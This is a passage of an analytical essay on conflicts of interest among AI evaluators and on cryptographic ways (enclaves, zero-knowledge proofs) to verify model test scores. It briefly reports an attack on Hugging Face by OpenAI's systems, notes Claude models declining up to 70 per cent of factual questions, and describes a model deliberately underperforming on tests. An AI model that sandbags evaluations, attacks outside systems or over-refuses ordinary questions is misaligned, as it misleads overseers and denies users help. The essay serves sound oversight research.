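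Anthropic's stake in Goodfire probably matters less for Goodfire's public findings than a similar stake in METR would for METR's, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Confidentiality may be the larger concern, since a company part-owned by Anthropic could see how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI had every reason to check for that risk and still chose Goodfire. Mowshowitz calls all four assessors good picks.

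American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a conflicted specialist run experiments but not write the conclusions.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. The exercise would have failed AEF-1's employment question because every tester worked for a direct competitor.

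The results were nevertheless fairly balanced. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept them from making many false statements but also made them less useful.

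Rivals have their own money and skill, so they don't need either from the company they are testing. But each company in the exercise knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models. That may have discouraged unfair criticism, but it could equally have discouraged harsh findings that were fair. OpenAI cautioned that each company knew its own models far better than the other's, which makes exact comparisons unfair.

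Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the head of another AI company suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Some people thought this unlikely because the competition is fierce. The 2025 exercise covered models that anyone could already use, and handing a rival an unreleased model would be a much bigger step.

### Family, friends and donors

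AEF-1 does address direct shareholdings by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependants. The hypothetical sister falls outside that group, as would a close friend or former colleague.

One case shows how hard it is to write a good rule on independence. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the spouse joined after the investigation ended. Neither a rule about shares nor one about current posts would cover a board seat taken up after an investigation. Transluce treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, which helps, but its automatic recusal rule for spouses covers significant financial interests and doesn't mention board seats.

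Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

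AEF-1 is about the evaluator's relationship with the developer, while the criticism about donors concerns third parties who own part of the developer. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, and Anthropic named Jane Street among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't cover people whose employer owns shares in an AI company.

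This tie is remote, and it isn't obvious which way it would bias METR. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want METR to go easy on the company, but people also fund safety research because they are worried about the companies they have invested in. Bak-Coleman's map shows that the connections are common, but not that any of them changed a finding. He says he is as concerned about whether the public will trust the evaluators as he is about actual influence.

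He also asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the charities that funded pollution inspectors. Most would be suspicious, and they would be right to want to know who the investors were. Evaluators could answer much of this objection by publishing the main AI holdings of their largest donors.

### The need to be invited back

An evaluator who publishes a harsh report might not get access to the next model. Bak-Coleman correctly argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this. METR takes no fees, but admits it could still lose access if it criticises a company's redactions.

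Evaluators cannot fix this with a standard alone, because developers control access. The September letter asks companies not to retaliate, but a company rarely needs to retaliate openly. It can release the next model on a tight schedule and say there was no time for an outside test.

Having several evaluators work for the same company would reduce the pressure on each of them, as long as they don't all fear the same thing. A legal right of access would reduce it more. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, so its experts don't need to stay on good terms with the company to see its next one.

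### What evaluators say in reply

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading labs are well suited to judging what models can do. Much of this is true. Someone who has helped train a large model knows where test results go wrong and which questions to ask the staff.

The shortage of experts explains why an evaluator would hire someone who left OpenAI last year, but not why that person should be negotiating a job with the company under evaluation, or why a report's checklist should leave out their old job at OpenAI.

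METR's internal policy goes well beyond the checklist. Under the policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, staff must write down every potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the list would have materially less trust in the assessment. The policy therefore covers friends, past jobs and job offers without naming each one. Its weakness is that METR has to guess what outsiders would think, and its staff presumably trust their colleagues more than a stranger would.

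Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing safety groups as too close to the top companies. A general contractor, one alternative, has fewer personal ties to AI labs but may have less experience with the most advanced models, and it may want those labs as customers.

### Evidence that sponsors affect results

There doesn't seem to be a good study of whether payment changes AI evaluators' findings, and with so few evaluators, one would be hard to do. Bak-Coleman points to medicine, where researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship many times. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined earlier comparisons of company-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices.

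Company-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found a treatment effective, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

The usual checks on study quality didn't explain the difference. Company-funded trials were about as well run as the others and did slightly better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by, for example, comparing its drug with a weak alternative or publishing only the trials that succeed. AI evaluations have close equivalents, such as allowing a model too few attempts at a dangerous task or commissioning four tests and publishing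 two.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, which makes those trials more like a developer's tests of its own model than like METR's work. An evaluator that controls its own methods should be less affected. But drug regulators can demand the underlying data, which most readers of AI evaluations can't do. Companies may also fund trials of drugs that were already more likely to work, so some of the difference may not be bias.

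The review didn't set out to measure donors' shares, friendships or job prospects, so it is even less informative about those. But it does give good reason to doubt that honest people using sound methods are enough.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

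Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. The rechecks may have been essential. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but rechecking METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up would take the same private data and a good deal of judgement.

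Two proposals for AI resemble parts of the Gujarat scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model and calls for trusted institutions to be in place before the first disaster. TÜV grew out of associations that steam-boiler owners set up in the nineteenth century to inspect their boilers. The industry paid for the inspections, but no single owner could cut off funding to an inspector who failed that owner's boiler.

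Pooling companies' payments would solve the problem of repeat business much better than the problem of friendships. It could also free evaluators from depending on a few rich donors. But if companies contribute voluntarily, the largest ones can threaten to leave, so the payments would probably have to be compulsory.

Having a regulator assign evaluators would also take the choice away from developers. The European Commission can already do this for its own investigations, but companies still find their own evaluators for routine tests under the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence such evaluators need. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be difficult now because it works best with many interchangeable auditors, and only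 a handful of groups can do what METR or Apollo does.

The same shortage limits how long cooling-off periods can be. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the firm's auditors leaves that audit to become the company's chief financial officer or take a similar post. A one-year gap between working for an AI developer and evaluating it seems bearable. A four-year ban, matching the period PNAS uses for disclosure, would be far too long. Anyone who had completed it by December 2026 would have left their company by around the time ChatGPT first appeared, and would know little first-hand about how companies now train models. It would be better to require evaluators to disclose four years of past jobs, bar them from evaluating a former employer for about a year, and immediately remove anyone in job talks with the developer from the evaluation.

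Governments could also license private verification bodies and withdraw the licence from any that did poor or biased work. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Licensing would make rules like AEF-1's legally binding, and inspectors could read the private version of a report to check whether its public conclusions were fair.

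The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a licensed body's approval might help a developer defend itself in court after an accident. If developers could also choose and directly pay the licensed body that assesses them, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, the most lenient body would attract the most business.

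## Proving a score without handing over the test or the model

Evaluators' independence matters so much because readers usually have to take somebody's word for a score. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. The public wants proof that a particular model earned a particular score, but the developer won't release the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) because rivals could copy the model, and the test holder won't release the questions for fear of contamination.

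At present the test holder usually concedes and sends its questions to the developer's servers, as ARC Prize does. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test private.

### Commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment fixes a file without revealing it. The test holder runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. If the holder publishes the fingerprint in June and shows an auditor the file in December, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nothing has changed. Short secrets need extra protection. Anyone could fingerprint the four possible answers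 to a multiple-choice question and see which one matches, so the holder first adds a long random number to each answer. (First Proof's encrypted answers served the same purpose.)

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys afterwards. It also fingerprints the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so outsiders can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip. Ideally the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise outsiders can tell only that some fixed program ran, without knowing what it did.

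A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer runs the model and produces a file showing that the committed weights produced a certain answer to a certain question. Running a model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify a product more quickly than by redoing the multiplication. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by the same random column of numbers and sees whether the results agree, which they almost certainly won't if the product is wrong. Proof systems apply similar random checks to the whole computation, and mask the numbers they reveal so that the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

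But the developer needs the questions to make the proof. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore hide the model from the public but can't by itself hide the test from the developer, whereas an enclave can do both.

### From 100 questions to a signed score

Here is how an enclave could handle the invented test of 100 chemistry questions.

1. The test holder puts the questions, answers and marking program in one file and publishes its fingerprint, 7c1e. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights, b40a. (Real fingerprints are much longer.)
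2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and loads the public testing software. Each of them asks the chip for a fresh signed record and checks that the right software is running.
3. Each encrypts its file so that only the enclave can open it, and sends it in. The software stops if either fingerprint doesn't match.
4. The model answers the questions, the program marks them, and the enclave releases a signed record with a score of 62. Then it shuts down and erases everything else.

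An outsider who has seen neither the questions nor the weights can now check the record.

| In the signed record | What the outsider compares it with |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the testing software | The outsider's own build of the public code |
| Test set 7c1e | The fingerprint that the test holder published |
| Model b40a | The fingerprint that the developer published |
| One attempt per question, no tools | The settings announced before the run |
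| 62 out of 100 | The score in the developer's announcement |
| The chip's signature | The manufacturer's certificate |

If the test holder had replaced one hard question after step 1, the fingerprint would no longer match. The check works only because a program marked the answers inside the enclave. If people mark them afterwards, the signature covers the answers but not the score.

### Trials in secure enclaves

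OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset, so neither risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing what to run.

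*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Cambridge that is closer to the worked example. The researchers ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip, compressing the model to four bits per parameter so that it would fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

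| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip. Most of the slowdown comes from running without a graphics chip. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with a suitable graphics chip.

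The graphics chip ran the uncompressed model, which probably explains much of its higher score. The design includes a signed record that a compressed model came from a particular original, so a developer can test the small version and sell the large one. But the seven-point gap suggests that the small version's score can be a poor guide to the large one's.

Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the test could be repeated on several makers' chips, so that users would need to trust only one of the makers. But a flaw in any of the chips could then leak the questions or the weights.

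Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by putting a real commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. The AI-auditing non-profit AVERI tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this was the first time two organisations had used enclaves to protect real secrets from each other in an evaluation.

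Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in the pilot's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot's technical report qualifies this claim. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them, and in this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the enclave's record, and that outsiders can't exactly reproduce the operating system because building it requires private keys. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

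Google also has physical possession of the machines. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's protection covers. The pilot therefore protected well against test questions slipping into training data by accident, but less well against a deliberate effort by Google. Nothing suggests Google made one. Running the same test on another company's cloud would remove much of the doubt, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

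AVERI's staff evaluated Gemini's answers themselves, and the technical report gives no scores, running times or costs. The pilot showed that two organisations could protect their secrets well enough to satisfy each other, but it didn't produce a score the public could check. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Google was an early funder of OpenMined, but OpenMined's main support for this work comes from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* puts that grant at $10.9 million over two years.

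Computing is no longer the main obstacle for a model of this size. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5 per cent on the H100, and say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. The pilot used only one chip, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of larger models, which need many chips working together.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of larger models

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate zero-knowledge proofs of test results across many kinds of model, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They proved each answer separately, attached the fingerprint of the weights and bundled the proofs so that anyone could add up the score. The test questions were public and the models were small. Each token a language model writes needs its own proof, so long answers took a great deal of computation to prove.

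Proving has since become much more efficient. The table compares an older system, zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), with two systems from November 2026. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes both newer systems.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
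| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The largest demonstration so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic released with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The model used, Llama 4 Maverick, needs only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes the task easier than its total parameter count suggests. Even so, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

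By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but neither option proves a test score. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices models normally make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Anthropic's team had a computer check the protocol's mathematics but only tested the programs that carry it out, so a programming error could still undermine a proof.

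Sable covers whole replies, including the random choices. At public prices for graphics chips, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each of the 100 chemistry questions and its answer fitted into that length, proving all the answers would take about two and a half hours and cost $6.40, which is cheap enough for routine use. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public, where an outsider with enough computing power could rerun the test instead.

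Long reasoning is a bigger problem. Epoch AI allows a million tokens per problem on FrontierMath. Sable's longest published proof covers 16,384 tokens. At the speed of that proof, proving a million tokens would take nearly seven hours, and the actual time would be longer because part of the work grows with the square of the length. The 16,384-token proof already used 72 of the chip's 96 gigabytes of memory.

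Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original 86 per cent of the time. On two other models, Solberg found that the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, so the effect on a test score may be small. But the proof covers only the whole-number version, so a company would have to serve that version for the proof to apply to the model its customers use.

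### What a proved score leaves open

A valid signature on a score doesn't show that the test is any good. An enclave could have certified every score on the original FrontierMath, in which 42 per cent of the problems later needed correction or removal. Commitments can help outsiders look for such faults without seeing the whole test. If the holder of a 100-question test commits to each question separately, a public lottery can then pick ten for outside experts to read, and the holder can't swap in better ones. With 42 faulty questions, the chance that all ten would be sound is about 0.3 per cent. The experts would still have to recognise the faults, which FrontierMath's early reviewers often didn't, and the ten questions might no longer be safe to use.

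It is harder to prove that a test elicited the model's full ability. A signed record can include the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the reasoning budget, and such a record would have settled much of the argument over o3's two FrontierMath scores. But it can't show that no better prompt exists. A dangerous model given one attempt at each weapons question would get a low score with a valid signature, and so would a model that deliberately underperformed.

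Further commitments could do much more to help ensure that customers get the tested model, which didn't happen with the o3 preview or Meta's experimental Llama 4. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the customer's model also runs in an enclave, which attaches the model's fingerprint and test result to each reply. South and colleagues suggest using fewer resources by having customers challenge the company to prove a few replies after receiving them. If a company secretly used a weaker model for 5 per cent of its replies, 60 random challenges would catch it about 95 per cent of the time.

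Matching weights aren't enough, because a company can also change the hidden instructions or shorten the model's reasoning. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proofs for individual replies that work with a provider's normal software and are meant to let customers verify these settings too. Fingerprints would also show when a test result is out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A changed fingerprint could trigger this expiry.

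The basic design doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 variants and publishing only the best signed score. An enclave makes this fairly easy to prevent, because the developer needs the test holder's encrypted file for every run. The holder could require software that records each run in a public log before unlocking the questions. Readers could then count the runs, and an entry without a score would show that someone had abandoned the run or withheld its score. Schnabl and colleagues' design already uses a public log, but it records the result after the run. The rule would also have to cover runs that are shut down early, since whoever rents the enclave can switch it off at any time.

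If the questions are public, as in South and colleagues' proofs, no log can guarantee a record of every run, because the developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and make a proof only for the run it wants to show.
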